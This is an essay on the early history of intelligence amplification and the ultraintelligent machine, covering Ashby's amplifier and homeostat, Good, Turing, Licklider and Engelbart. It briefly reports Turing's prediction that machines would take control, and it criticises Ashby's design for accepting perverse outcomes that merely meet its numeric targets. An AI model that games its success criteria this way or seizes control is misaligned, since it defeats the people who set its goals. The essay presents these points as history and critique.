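# Intelligence amplification and the ultraintelligent machine: what the terms meant and whether one leads to the other

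## The early literature and its vocabulary

Intelligence amplification means getting more problem-solving power out of a system than its builder or user puts in. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby popularized the idea in 1956 with his design for an "intelligence-amplifier", a machine that would solve problems too hard for the people who built it. Within a few years American researchers were using similar terms for a different idea, that of a person who thinks better with a computer's help. The term "ultraintelligent machine" comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who used it in 1965 for a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Most writers now say "superintelligence", which they define in slightly different ways.

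Nearly all of this vocabulary goes back to a few papers, talks and reports from 1945 to 1970. Much of the later confusion arose because they were meant for very different audiences.

### Who wrote, and for whom

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American military research during the Second World War, wrote for the educated public. *As We May Think*, published in the Atlantic Monthly in July 1945, describes the memex, an imaginary desk in which a scholar would keep a whole library on microfilm and link documents into "trails" that colleagues could copy. The desk does no reasoning. Bush wanted to help scholars use the written record, which is why people who hoped to strengthen human thinking later claimed him as a forerunner. One of them, the engineer Douglas Engelbart, read the article in 1945 and again around 1961, and in 1962 he sent Bush a draft of his own work but never received a reply.

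In Britain, the discussion was about machines that think for themselves. Alan Turing, the mathematician whose 1936 work underlies the theory of computing, published *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in the philosophy journal Mind in 1950. He set aside the metaphysics and asked whether a machine could answer questions over a teleprinter as a person would. The following year, in a Manchester talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he said that once machines had begun to think, they would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

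Ashby came to the subject from medicine. The list of his works in Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999) begins with blood serum and the anatomy of the brain in mental deficiency, and adaptation and equilibrium first appear in the titles around 1940. In 1952 Ashby published a book, *Design for a Brain*, and a paper for philosophers of science, *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* In 1956, when he was director of research at Barnwood House, a psychiatric hospital in Gloucester, he published the paper *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* in *Automata Studies*, a technical collection edited by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) was written for a wider audience of physiologists, psychologists and sociologists who were not engineers but wanted to use cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Asaro counts nine translations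 of the book within ten years, including the Russian and French in 1957, so Ashby's way of speaking about intelligence spread far beyond the small group who read *Automata Studies*.

Good had worked with Turing on German ciphers during the war. His writings on the subject are scattered. He published a page in the Journal of the Royal Statistical Society in 1951, then a research report for IBM and a magazine article on machine judgement in 1959. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) is a short essay in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of "partly-baked ideas" that he edited. His paper on the ultraintelligent machine appeared in 1965 in a yearbook for computer specialists, and in 1970 he returned to the social consequences in *Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers*. Good was open about speculating, and he ended the 1962 essay by conceding that his expectations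 might be wrong.

The American proposals for helping people think came from a psychologist, Licklider, and an engineer, Engelbart. Licklider wrote *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) for engineers who studied how people and machines work together. Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* was an October 1962 report from the Stanford Research Institute to the US Air Force's research office, which paid for the work. A version for general technical readers, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, came out in 1963.

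The British authors also knew one another. Turing, Ashby and Good all belonged to the Ratio Club, a London dining club for people interested in brains and machines. *The Mechanical Mind in History* (Husbands, Holland and Wheeler, 2008) has a chapter on the club. Its three editors object to histories that begin the mechanisation of mind with the digital computer and the American programs of the late 1950s. Such histories leave readers poorly prepared for Ashby's amplifier, which was a scheme for coupling one physical system to another and makes little sense to someone who pictures a programmer at a keyboard.

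### Computers around 1960

Good recalled that, until then, people at conferences had often remarked that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, except when it breaks down. He thought this remark was becoming less convincing because computers could play draughts and prove elementary theorems, sometimes with better proofs than their programmers would have thought of.

Good's example is a proof that a triangle with two equal sides, OA and OB, has equal angles at A and B. Schoolbooks prove this by drawing an extra line from O down the middle. The proof Good admired instead compares the triangle AOB with itself read backwards, BOA. The side OA equals OB, the side OB equals OA, and the angle at O is the same both ways, so the two triangles are congruent and the angles at A and B are equal. The argument is neat but less novel than Good's praise suggests, since Pappus of Alexandria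 had it in the fourth century. The programmers' surprise shows that a machine could produce a proof they had not put in. It is weaker evidence of mathematical originality, and Good admitted that programs had so far produced little original thought.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose 1959 paper Good cites, wrote a draughts program that improved with practice until it played better than Samuel did.

Few users of such a machine touched it themselves. They wrote out a program, punched it on cards, handed the deck to an operator and came back hours later, or the next day, for a printout. Operators ran the decks one after another in batches so that an expensive machine never stood idle, and one wrong card could delay the user by another day. Batch operation suited a calculation that somebody had already worked out in full, but it was useless to a person who wanted to try something, look at the result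 and think again. Licklider complained of this "inflexible dependence on predetermined programs".

Licklider and Engelbart needed a computer that would respond while the user was still thinking, and hardly anyone had one. Work on machines that solve problems alone avoided this problem, because those can run overnight with no one present.

### Bits, feedback, networks and reinforcement

Four technical ideas recur in these texts, and none of them is hard.

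A bit is the amount of choice in one yes-or-no answer. Singling out one card from eight takes three bits, because the set must be halved three times. Singling out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits. Each doubling of the possibilities adds one bit, so twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find one item in a million. Shannon based his 1948 theory of communication on this measure. Ashby applied it to problem solving, which he regarded as the selection of an acceptable answer from a set of possible ones. The measure is limited because it ignores what is being chosen. A choice among a thousand wallpapers and a choice among a thousand diagnoses both come to about ten bits, though most people would call only the diagnosis a test of intelligence.

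Feedback occurs when the result of an action returns as an input to whatever produced it. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below 20 degrees and off when it rises above that. The heating changes the temperature, which in turn controls the switch. The designer sets the target, and the loop corrects for disturbances the designer never thought of, such as an open window or a cold night. This is why feedback appealed to cyberneticians as a model of living things. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby applied a related idea to the nervous system. He held that every encounter with the environment leaves traces in it, and that as encounters multiply, the animal's behaviour tends to become better adapted.

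An artificial neural network consists of many simple units that pass signals to one another. Each unit multiplies its incoming signals by numbers called weights, adds up the results and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. For example, a unit with two inputs, each with a weight of 1, switches on only when both inputs are on if its threshold is 2, but needs just one of them if its threshold is 1. Only a number has changed, not the wiring, so a procedure that adjusts the numbers can alter what the network does without anyone rewriting it. The best-known network of the time was Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, which he described in reports from the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory between 1958 and 1960. The idea is much older, and Husbands and colleagues find a very early form of it in the work of Alfred Smee, a nineteenth-century surgeon to the Bank of England. Good suspected that clever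 programming might not be enough for real intelligence, and that engineers might have to build random-looking networks of this kind into the machine, with many parts working at once.

Learning by reinforcement means making an action more likely after success and less likely after failure. Donald Michie, another wartime colleague of Turing's, showed in 1961 that this needs no computer. He used about three hundred matchboxes, one for each position in noughts and crosses, and filled them with coloured beads that stood for the possible moves. To move, the operator draws a bead at random from the right box. If the box holds two red beads and two blue, the chance of drawing red is one in two. If red then leads to a win, the operator puts the bead back with three more red ones, which raises the chance to five in seven. After a loss, the operator removes the bead. Over many games the system comes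 to play well, though Michie never specified which moves were good.

Reinforcement undermines the old conference remark. Samuel wrote rules for improving at draughts, and the good moves came out of the practice. Good observed of such cases, as he first had in 1959, that people tend to say a machine has made a judgement when it reaches a decision whose logic its designers and programmers do not fully understand. That is a fair description of how the word is used, but it would be a poor test of intelligence, since people can also fail to understand a badly made machine.

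### Two senses of "intelligence amplification"

In Ashby's sense, an intelligence-amplifier is a machine that selects answers its designer could not. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* illustrates this with chess. A computer can be no better than its programmer if the programmer writes down every good move, but if it works out more alternatives than the programmer could and keeps a better record of what succeeded, it will sooner or later make better decisions.

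Intelligence amplification, in the augmentation sense, makes a person more capable. Engelbart defined his aim as increasing a man's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it for his own purposes and find solutions. Tools, methods and training all contribute to this.

The senses differ in whether the machine can do the intellectual work without a person. Samuel's program can play draughts better than Samuel without his help, whereas the memex, a desk full of microfilm, needs a scholar to use it.

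Ashby is partly to blame for the mixing of the two meanings. He compares intelligence with physical power, noting that a workman with an engine commands far more power than his muscles could supply, and says that a "brain-worker" with an amplifier of the same ratio could bring an I.Q. of a million to his problems. This sounds as though the worker has become cleverer. A few pages later, Ashby describes the machine selecting without further reference to its designer, and says outright that its intelligence exceeds the designer's. TIME's *Science* column took up the first idea, telling readers that machines could "amplify" human intelligence as a bulldozer's engine amplifies the driver's muscles. Someone who read only that would have taken Ashby for an ally of Licklider. Engelbart then discussed Ashby's term in his 1962 report and related his own project to it, and after that the phrase was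 used in both traditions.

The slogan "AI versus IA" added to the confusion. McCarthy had chosen the name "artificial intelligence" for a summer workshop in 1956, and later writers reversed the initials to name the rival programme of helping people think. But IA in the slogan covers only the augmentation sense. Despite its name, Ashby's amplifier belongs with AI. McCarthy co-edited the volume in which it appeared. The editorial introduction to the 1981 reprint, in the chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, says that workers in artificial intelligence very commonly use Ashby's basic process.

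The journalist John Markoff gave the best-known account of the two camps. His *Two computer scientists, two visions* (2024) describes a split about sixty years ago between people who wanted computers to expand the power of the human mind and people who wanted computers to replace it. Engelbart usually represents the first camp and McCarthy the second. They ran laboratories a few miles apart near Stanford University in the 1960s. According to List Apart's *Douglas Engelbart and the Means to an End*, mainstream computer scientists in that decade expected robots to take over human thinking before long, so Engelbart's project looked like a stopgap.

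This contrast describes the two camps' aims well, but it is a less reliable guide to what particular people believed or supported. Licklider, who wrote the symbiosis paper, joined the Pentagon's research agency in 1962 and funded work in both camps, including McCarthy's and Engelbart's. Engelbart may not have regarded augmentation as the cautious choice. Bernstein (2024), reviewing Thierry Bardini's *Bootstrapping* (2000), the standard history of Engelbart's laboratory, takes from it the lesson that Engelbart was not alarmed that his research might lead to a "singularity", a runaway growth of intelligence, and even welcomed the prospect. This is weak evidence, because it is a reviewer's interpretation and uses a word that became common only decades later, but it fits badly with the idea that only one camp wanted superhuman intellect.

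Samuel's program surpassed its maker only at draughts. An ultraintelligent machine would have to surpass everyone at every intellectual activity, and no amplifier in Ashby's sense described in the early papers came close. Augmentation also falls short, because good tools have so far only made people more capable than they were without them. Engelbart hoped the gains would build on one another if people used improved tools to improve the tools themselves, a strategy he called bootstrapping. Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling, but if it did have one, he looked to specially bred men and women for the great advance, and perhaps also for a way past the ceiling. The question is whether either kind of amplification, by any of these routes, could produce an intellect far above any human's.

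## Ashby's intelligence-amplifier

Ashby opens his 1956 paper, *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, with social and economic problems. He thought people had built a civilisation that they could not understand and that was getting out of hand. Their first instinct would be to look for a Napoleon or an Archimedes, but in the test results he had seen, IQ scores above 150 were scarce and none exceeded 200. Breeding cleverer people seemed to him misdirected, as if the Romans had tried to solve their engineering problems by breeding stronger slaves. The steam engine eventually solved those problems, and he wanted an equivalent for thought.

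The IQ of a million comes from the same comparison. A workman in 1956 could use a thousand horsepower, though his own muscles supplied only about a tenth of one. That is a ratio of 10,000, and multiplying an average IQ of 100 by it gives a million.

The million makes little sense as a literal figure, because an IQ score only places a person relative to other people. Horsepower, by contrast, has a true zero, so an engine can have ten thousand times the power of a man. David Wechsler, whose distribution Ashby reproduced, set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. If scores follow the normal curve, about one person in 77 billion would reach 200, so the emptiness at the right of Ashby's graph comes largely from how the scale works. The engine analogy does not depend on the figure, only on the idea that a small input can control a large output.

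### Problems as selections

Ashby asked where answers to problems can be found, rather than what intelligence "really" is. He replied that they are everywhere, because any random sequence contains all of them if it is long enough. A child could doodle cos²x + sin²x = 1 by accident. The equation has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 letters and signs, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so about 73 binary digits are enough to encode it. He then treated the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as binary digits and calculated that every cubic centimetre of air emits the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. The estimate is reasonable, since that volume holds some 2.5 × 10¹⁹ molecules and each collides several billion times a second.

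The air is not a mathematician, because it emits the false equation cos²x + sin²x = 2 as readily as the true one, cos²x + sin²x = 1. A child who learns some mathematics stops writing down the false versions and so, as Ashby put it, becomes less productive and more selective. He thought the rare ability was rejecting bad ideas, and that people were wrong to admire genius for producing new ones, which a kaleidoscope or a sheep's entrails can supply in any quantity. He also saw intelligence tests as tests of selection. In one, an examiner shows a child a toy car, a dog and a shoe, hides the dog under a cover and asks what is there. The child has to pick one word out of all the words it might say.

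The idea that solving a problem means selecting an answer is close to true by definition, since one can describe any answer as a member of the set of possible answers. It was of practical value to Ashby because it implied that a machine that selects better than its builder will solve problems that the builder cannot.

### Selection in two stages

Ashby pointed out that a stoker can keep a whole factory running without breaking the law of conservation of energy, although a medieval engineer who understood levers and pulleys would have said that no machine can give out more work than a man puts in. First the stoker lifts coal into the furnace, and the energy he spends equals the energy the coal gains by being raised. Then the coal burns and drives the wheels. Energy is conserved in both stages, but the second draws on a different and much larger store.

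Selection can also work in two stages. A gardener chooses a sieve of a certain mesh, and the sieve then separates out the stones. Similarly, the directors of a large firm appoint a personnel manager, who then chooses the staff.

Ashby's most exact example is a telephone call. He wants a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000, which is a selection of about 15.6 bits (log₂ 50,000). Ashby's one-bit selection has therefore led to a 15.6-bit selection by the secretary.

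Ashby's one bit was enough in this example because the compilers of the directory had already stored the rest of the information by matching names with numbers. Without their work, the secretary would have had to ring 50,000 strangers.

### A machine that can rest only on the answer

Ashby warned readers not to confuse the designers' problem, which is how to build the solving machine, with the machine's problem, which is the one the designers want solved. His example of the second was to find an organisation of society that stays stable with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family.

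Ashby used X for the part of the world that has to change and S for the solver. The state of X affects S through one channel, and S affects X through another. The whole can stay in a state permanently only if X and S can each rest under the conditions that the other supplies. Each part therefore has what Ashby called a "power of veto" over the other's resting states.

To use the veto, the designer builds S so that it can rest only when it receives a signal that the wanted condition holds in X, then connects the two and leaves them alone. Until the condition holds, S keeps moving and repeatedly changes X. Once it holds, S comes to rest and stops disturbing X, leaving X in the wanted condition.

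Ashby added a source of random variation, such as a noisy vacuum tube, to answer the possible objection that all the variation comes from S, and so from the designer. S passes the noise on to X until the wanted condition holds, then blocks the noise. The designer then supplies only the test for the candidates that the noise generates.

In symbols, let ξ be the state of the world and σ the state of the solver. A function g sorts the states of the world into two classes, with g(ξ) = γ₂ if the wanted condition holds and g(ξ) = γ₁ if it does not. In each unit of time the pair changes as follows, where ν is the random input:

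(ξ, σ) → (χ_σ(ξ), s_{g(ξ),ν}(σ))

The symbol χ_σ stands for the way the world changes while the solver is in state σ, and s for the way the solver changes. The designer has to ensure that the solver always changes state when the condition is missing and never does when it holds, so that s_{γ₁,ν}(σ) ≠ σ and s_{γ₂,ν}(σ) = σ for every σ and ν.

Ashby's theorem is that if the process reaches a limit ξ*, then g(ξ*) = γ₂. The proof is that the solver has stopped changing at a limit, but every state of the solver changes under γ₁, so the class must be γ₂, and the wanted condition holds.

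The theorem rules out stopping at a wrong answer, but it does not guarantee that the process will stop. It stops only when both the solver (S) and the world (X) settle. If S had no effect on X, X could stay in an unwanted state while S kept changing for ever.

Ashby thought the amplifier would run on the natural tendency of systems to move towards equilibrium, much as an engineer raises ore from a mine by coupling it to a process that runs down by itself, such as a fire driving an engine. In *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi objects to a similar claim in the later edition of *Design for a Brain*, because some chaotic systems wander over almost all their possible states and never settle. He proposes replacing "equilibrium" with "attractor", a set of states that a system approaches and then stays within, which may be a repeating cycle. That would suit an economy better,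 since economies rarely stand still, but the designer would then need a test that allows movement within limits.

### The homeostat

Ashby had already built a small machine on this principle, the homeostat, described in *Design for a Brain*. It has four boxes, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The angle of each magnet sets the current that its box sends to the other three, and those currents turn the other magnets. On each connection, one control sets the direction of the current's effect and another sets its strength. With some settings the magnets come to the centre and return there after a push, while with others each movement increases the next and the magnets swing away faster and faster.

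When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and a stepping switch moves to its next position. Each position applies different settings, which Ashby had taken from a published table of random numbers. The switch keeps stepping until the magnets return. Each of the four switches has 25 positions, giving 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations (the 1956 paper gives about 300,000). Ashby did not know in advance which of them would work.

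In one test, Ashby used a single box that fed its output back into itself, and he reversed the connection so that the magnet's position became unstable. The first new setting happened to stabilize it. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. The machine found a stable setting on its own, but the problem was easy because any setting that made the feedback negative would work.

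He also tried a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. With three boxes running, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. The system became unstable, the switches stepped, and it settled again. When he gently lifted the fibre away, the system became unstable once more, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

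Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot, which keeps an aeroplane level as long as it is connected to the ailerons the right way round. An automatic pilot connected backwards will increase every roll until the plane turns over. A homeostat connected backwards would also make the roll worse at first, but the growing error would make its switches step until they reached a setting that levelled the plane. Ashby admitted that the homeostat was not well suited to flying.

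The principle does not require magnets and water troughs. Turing wrote to Ashby that the ACE, a computer Turing was working on, could try variations of behaviour and accept or reject them in the same way. Ashby also attempted a larger machine, the Dispersive and Multistable System, or DAMS. In *Volume 15 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, which he began in 1951, he concluded that DAMS was too small to show the behaviour he wanted, in which many partly independent subsystems adapt separately.

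### How long the search takes

Ashby devoted the second half of his paper to the objection that a machine working by trial and error would take too long. A problem with n parts, each of which can take k values, has kⁿ possible combinations, and as n grows there are soon too many to try.

Ashby's first illustration is a bad one because it miscounts the possible moves in chess. He imagines a board with ten white and ten black men, each with six possible moves, and looks ahead two moves for each side. He counts 6¹⁰ possibilities at each step and 6⁴⁰ for all four, which would take hundreds of millions of billions of years to check at a million a second. But 6¹⁰ is the number of ways to move all ten men at once. A chess player moves one man at a time, so there are about 60 choices at each step and 60⁴, or about 13 million, for all four. Checking these at the same speed would take 13 seconds. Exhaustive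 search of a whole game is still infeasible, because the number of possibilities multiplies with every further move.

His second illustration is sound. If the answer has a thousand components with a hundred possible values each, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, combinations. If the machine can settle each component independently, it needs only 1,000 × 100 trials. The theoretical minimum is lower still. If each test could rule out half of the remaining possibilities, the number of tests would be the base-2 logarithm of the number of combinations, which is also the number of binary digits needed to write the answer.

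| Method | Number of trials | Time at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 10²⁰⁰⁰ | about 3 × 10¹⁹⁹² years |
| One component at a time | 100,000 | about 28 hours |
| Halving the possibilities | about 6,644 | about 1 hour 51 minutes |

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby illustrated the same point with a search for one particular atom in the visible universe, which he took to contain about 10⁷³ atoms. Checking them one by one at a million a second would take longer than anyone could wait. Repeatedly asking which half of the remaining atoms includes the right one would take about 243 questions, or just over four minutes at one question a second. This much faster search depends on being able to get answers to such questions, a condition Ashby acknowledged with the words "assuming it possible".

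Which row of the table applies depends on what a failed trial reveals. A combination lock with a thousand dials illustrates the difference. If the lock only opens or stays shut, each failure eliminates one combination out of 10²⁰⁰⁰. If each dial clicks at its correct number, a thief can set the dials one at a time. Halving the possibilities with each trial would require an informant who knows enough about the combination to say which half contains it. The basic amplifier is like the lock without clicks, because its solver receives only a signal of whether the wanted condition holds. To make the search practical, the designer has to get more information from each failure or exclude most of the possibilities from the search.

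Searching in a model instead of the real thing can save time. Leverrier and Adams found Neptune by calculating where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the observed disturbances in Uranus's orbit. Ashby says this took them a few months, whereas a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. But speed alone does not make an exhaustive search feasible. A model that runs a million trials every microsecond only reduces 3 × 10¹⁹⁹² years to about 3 × 10¹⁹⁸⁰.

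Models matter more once the problem is separable. If the goal includes a family's yearly income, each trial on a real country takes at least a year, so even the 100,000 trials of the second row would take 100,000 years. A fast model could run them in a day, but the results would be useful only if the model were accurate. Ashby later treated the model as necessary. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, present a theorem that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. An amplifier that governed an economy well would have to contain, in some form, a good theory of the economy.

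The parts of a problem often constrain one another, so most combinations never arise. Four separate chair legs, each free to move and turn in space, would have 24 degrees of freedom in total, but when joined in a chair they have six because they move together.

Continuity also helps the search. If a small change in a design makes only a small change in its performance, a few samples show which way to go. Ashby's example was aircraft design, in which the search for the best shape goes quickly except near critical speeds, where performance changes abruptly. He thought chess a misleading test for a mechanical brain because moving a rook by one square can completely change the value of a position. Continuity does not always lead to the best answer, since a search that accepts only improvements can stop at a design that is better than similar designs but not the best overall.

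Past experience lets a searcher rule out whole regions. Ashby drew a board of 144 squares, 40 of them black. If the black squares lie at random, a searcher needs 3.6 trials (144/40) on average to hit one. If the searcher knows that some quarters of the board are chequered and the others all white, they can jump elsewhere after two white squares in a row, and the average falls to about 2.4. That saves a third of the trials, which is far too little for a problem with 10²⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

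Ashby put most of his hope in systems that split into parts. In a system where dxᵢ/dt = fᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ), each variable's rate of change can depend on all the others. He called such a system reducible if its variables form two groups, P and Q, and those in Q have no effect on those in P, so that ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ is zero whenever xᵢ is in P and xⱼ is in Q. If P has no effect on Q either, the system is completely reducible, and one can solve the two parts separately. A system may also split temporarily, because a variable that happens to stay constant passes on no changes to the others.

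Everyday life depends on most things not affecting each other. Ashby remarked in *Cybernetics* that if everything affected everything else, turning the page of a book might change the lights and start the table moving. He worked out how many trials this independence saves for a machine with 50 inputs of 25 values each. There are about 10⁷⁰ joint settings, but if each input goes to its own separate part, 1,250 trials are enough.

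It is much less clear that an economy separates into independent parts in this way. The unknowns in Ashby's example are the ratio of coal to oil production, the yearly investment in heavy industry and the gap between skilled and unskilled wages. More heavy industry would change the demand for both coal and skilled workers. Ashby said there was reason to expect temporary separations in social systems, and he was encouraged by Shannon's discovery that the switching circuits engineers need are far simpler than the most complex ones that theory allows. But he admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately, and he claimed only that success had not been ruled out.

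### Can a machine do more than its designer put in?

Ashby had dealt with this objection in his 1952 chess paper, which Conant (1981) reprinted next to the amplifier paper in *Mechanisms of Intelligence*. The editorial introduction in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* explains that chess was only the example. Ashby's general question was whether a machine can show more design than its designer gave it. The Argument from Design, a traditional argument for the existence of God, assumes that it cannot. Ashby answered that a machine can if its designer lets it use information from its own experience, in which case the environment is also a designer.

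In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby conceded to the objector that the total selection can never exceed the sum of the separate selections. Singling out one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits, so a 2-bit choice followed by a 3-bit choice leaves 0.7 of a bit for somebody or something else to supply. What people call amplification is therefore "supplementation" from another source, which Ashby likened to a child whose feats of strength are actually performed by the father. Someone designing a crane has to remember this, but someone using it to unload a locomotive from a ship can forget it, because the locomotive couldn't be unloaded without the crane.

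A thermostat shows how large the gain can be. If a water bath needs its temperature corrected up or down 100 times a day, the thermostat makes 36,500 one-bit decisions in a year. If designing it takes 1,000 bits, the output is about 36 times the input. The gain comes from repetition, and the thermometer supplies the missing information by measuring the temperature each time.

The homeostat did worse by this measure. In 1952 Ashby noted in his journal that its amplification factor was less than one, and that he had been the first to say so. This is plausible, because choosing one combination out of 390,625 is worth at most 18.6 bits, and Ashby must have made far more choices than that to design it. The homeostat showed that a machine can find settings its designer did not foresee, but it was not evidence of a net gain.

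The machine's cleverness cannot come from the random source, which supplies bad candidates as readily as good ones. In *What is an intelligent machine?*, a later paper, Ashby says that people and computers alike can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information. A machine cut off from the world is therefore bound by the designer's limit, but it can exceed that limit if it can test its guesses against something the designer does not know, as Samuel's draughts program did when it learned from play. Ashby thought this already happened in nature. Genes cannot hold enough information to specify an adult mammal's behaviour in detail, so they build a brain that takes the rest from its surroundings.

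### Is a sieve intelligent?

At the end of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby argues that problem solving is largely selection, that selection can be amplified, and that intellectual power can therefore be amplified too. A gardener's sieve is an awkward case for this argument. After one choice by the gardener, it makes thousands of correct selections, so by Ashby's reasoning a better sieve would be more intelligent, yet nobody thinks a sieve has a mind.

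Ashby would have answered that he meant appropriate selection on hard problems. If a talking box kept giving correct answers to difficult questions, he wrote, people could hardly deny that it was showing the behavioural equivalent of high intelligence. That is reasonable, but bits don't measure difficulty, as with the wallpapers and the diagnoses, and the number of bits depends on how the choice is described. In one exercise, he asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. The correct answer is almost 50,000 bits if the alternatives are all the ways of printing 15,000 dots, each in one of ten shades, but 1.6 bits if the alternatives are the three submitted drawings from which the Queen chose.

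Klaus Krippendorff's entry in Principia Cybernetica Web gives a stricter definition. It requires one system that generates alternatives, another that selects among them by an outside criterion, and information that circulates between them until the criterion is met. This excludes the sieve, which generates nothing and receives no feedback. The editorial introduction in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* goes further and ties high intelligence to the efficient use of information.

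Efficiency seems the better standard, but Ashby's simplest design also falls short of it. A machine that draws settings from random noise responds to a failure only by drawing again. It passes Krippendorff's test and might solve a hard problem given enough time, but most of what people would call intelligence lies in the models and constraints that shorten the search. In the simple design, the designer has to supply these.

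### Who recognises a good answer?

The amplifier needs a signal to stop, which is easy to provide for some problems. Calculating the position of Neptune was hard, but anyone with a good telescope could check the answer. Ashby believed many social problems were similar because what people want, such as food for a growing population, is "often simple enough in aim".

His own list of conditions suggests otherwise. A government could bring unemployment below 100,000 by conscripting everyone without a job. It could reduce the recorded number of violent crimes by frightening victims out of reporting them. Inflation could lift every family's income above £500 a year without making any family better off. A solver that stops as soon as the numbers meet the conditions would accept any of these outcomes. The designer could add conditions to exclude such cases, but only by foreseeing them, and the machine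 was supposed to make that foresight unnecessary.

A related difficulty arose with the glass fibre, even though the homeostat worked as intended. The machine found settings that passed its test, but they failed when Ashby removed the fibre. An answer that passes a test under one set of conditions may fail when those conditions change, and conditions in a society change constantly.

Games have the same problem even though their rules are exact, because a good move twenty turns before checkmate is much harder to recognise than checkmate itself. Ashby worried, while planning a chess-playing amplifier in his journal, that a rule for eliminating wrong moves might eliminate too much. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), doubted that the theory of perfect play describes real contests. Nelson, he wrote, relied on a realistic judgement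 of how inexperienced his opponents were at sea. If so, the same move may be good against one admiral and a blunder against another, and no fixed test of the position can distinguish the two cases.

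## Computers that amplify people: Licklider and Engelbart

Ashby's designer has to specify what counts as a good answer before switching the machine on, and plays no part after that. Licklider wanted the person to keep thinking while the computer worked. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, he pointed out that many problems are hard to think through in advance. People would solve them sooner by guessing, trying something and looking at the result, with a computer to expose flaws in their reasoning along the way. Someone working like this can also change the goal if they notice halfway through that it was badly chosen.

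Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology. A fig tree, for example, cannot reproduce without a particular insect to pollinate it, and the insect's larva lives and feeds inside the tree's ovary. He thought no such partnership between people and computers existed yet. An ordinary tool only extends the arm or eye of someone who supplies all the direction. In the large computer-centred control systems of the 1950s, the operators mostly did the jobs that engineers could not feasibly automate, so they were helping the machine.

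### Licklider's record of his own work

In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider looked for a time-and-motion study of scientific or technical thinking. He found none, so he recorded how he spent his own working hours. Keeping records soon became the main thing he did, so he recorded less detail than he had planned.

Licklider spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures to a common form. He then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know. He also spent hours plotting graphs that made a relation obvious as soon as they were finished.

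Licklider studied only himself and admitted that the sample was inadequate. He hoped he was not typical but feared he was. The 85 per cent also depends on where one draws the line between preparation and thinking, since a person who plots points by hand may notice something odd while doing so.

Taken at face value, the figure limits how much faster a computer could have made him. If a computer had done all the preparation instantly, the remaining 15 per cent would still have taken as long as before, so he would have worked about 6.7 times as fast. Halving the preparation time would have made him about 1.7 times as fast. Those are large gains for a scientist, but far below Ashby's factor of 10,000.

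The calculation assumes that Licklider would have worked on the same problems with a computer as without one. But he said that clerical feasibility, rather than intellectual capability, had decided "to an embarrassingly great extent" what he attempted. A computer might therefore have let him take on questions he would otherwise have avoided, and hours saved do not measure that benefit.

### The division of labour

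Licklider based his division of labour on what people and computers did well in 1960. People are slow and make mistakes, but their nervous systems use many channels at once, and they can change their plans when they learn something new. Computers were fast and accurate, but they did only one or a few elementary operations at a time and could not depart from their programs.

The person would therefore set the goals, form hypotheses, ask questions and judge the results. The person would also remember, for example, that somebody did possibly relevant work around 1947, and have an idea which journals might have published it. There are so many kinds of rare events that a system cannot ignore them all, so the person would handle those too.

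In Licklider's proposal, the computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw graphs. It could also make simple evaluations of a proposed course of action when there was a basis for formal statistical analysis. Licklider wanted it to do some diagnosis and pattern recognition too, but in a "clearly secondary" role. With the six speech experiments, he would have asked whether the results agreed, the computer would have converted the figures and drawn the curves, and he would then have decided what any disagreement meant.

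Licklider thought the boundary between the person's work and the computer's would sometimes be unclear. If both recalled relevant precedents, and the computer then suggested what the person already felt was right, nobody could say which of them had made the decision. He also wrote that people would set the goals, the most important of the human tasks, "at least in the early years", which left open whether they always would.

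The computers of 1960 could not do their share of the work. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with one. The commander formulates the problem one day and spends the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate the answer. The output is twenty feet of printed numbers that only suggest a tactic to explore by simulation, and the battle is over before the simulation can begin.

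The commander lost the week waiting for a turn on the machine, so faster calculation would not have helped. Licklider proposed time-sharing, in which a computer switches rapidly among many users, so that each gets a quick response and pays only part of the cost. He also wanted a display on which the person and the computer could both draw and write. No computer display he knew of was as convenient as a pencil and pad.

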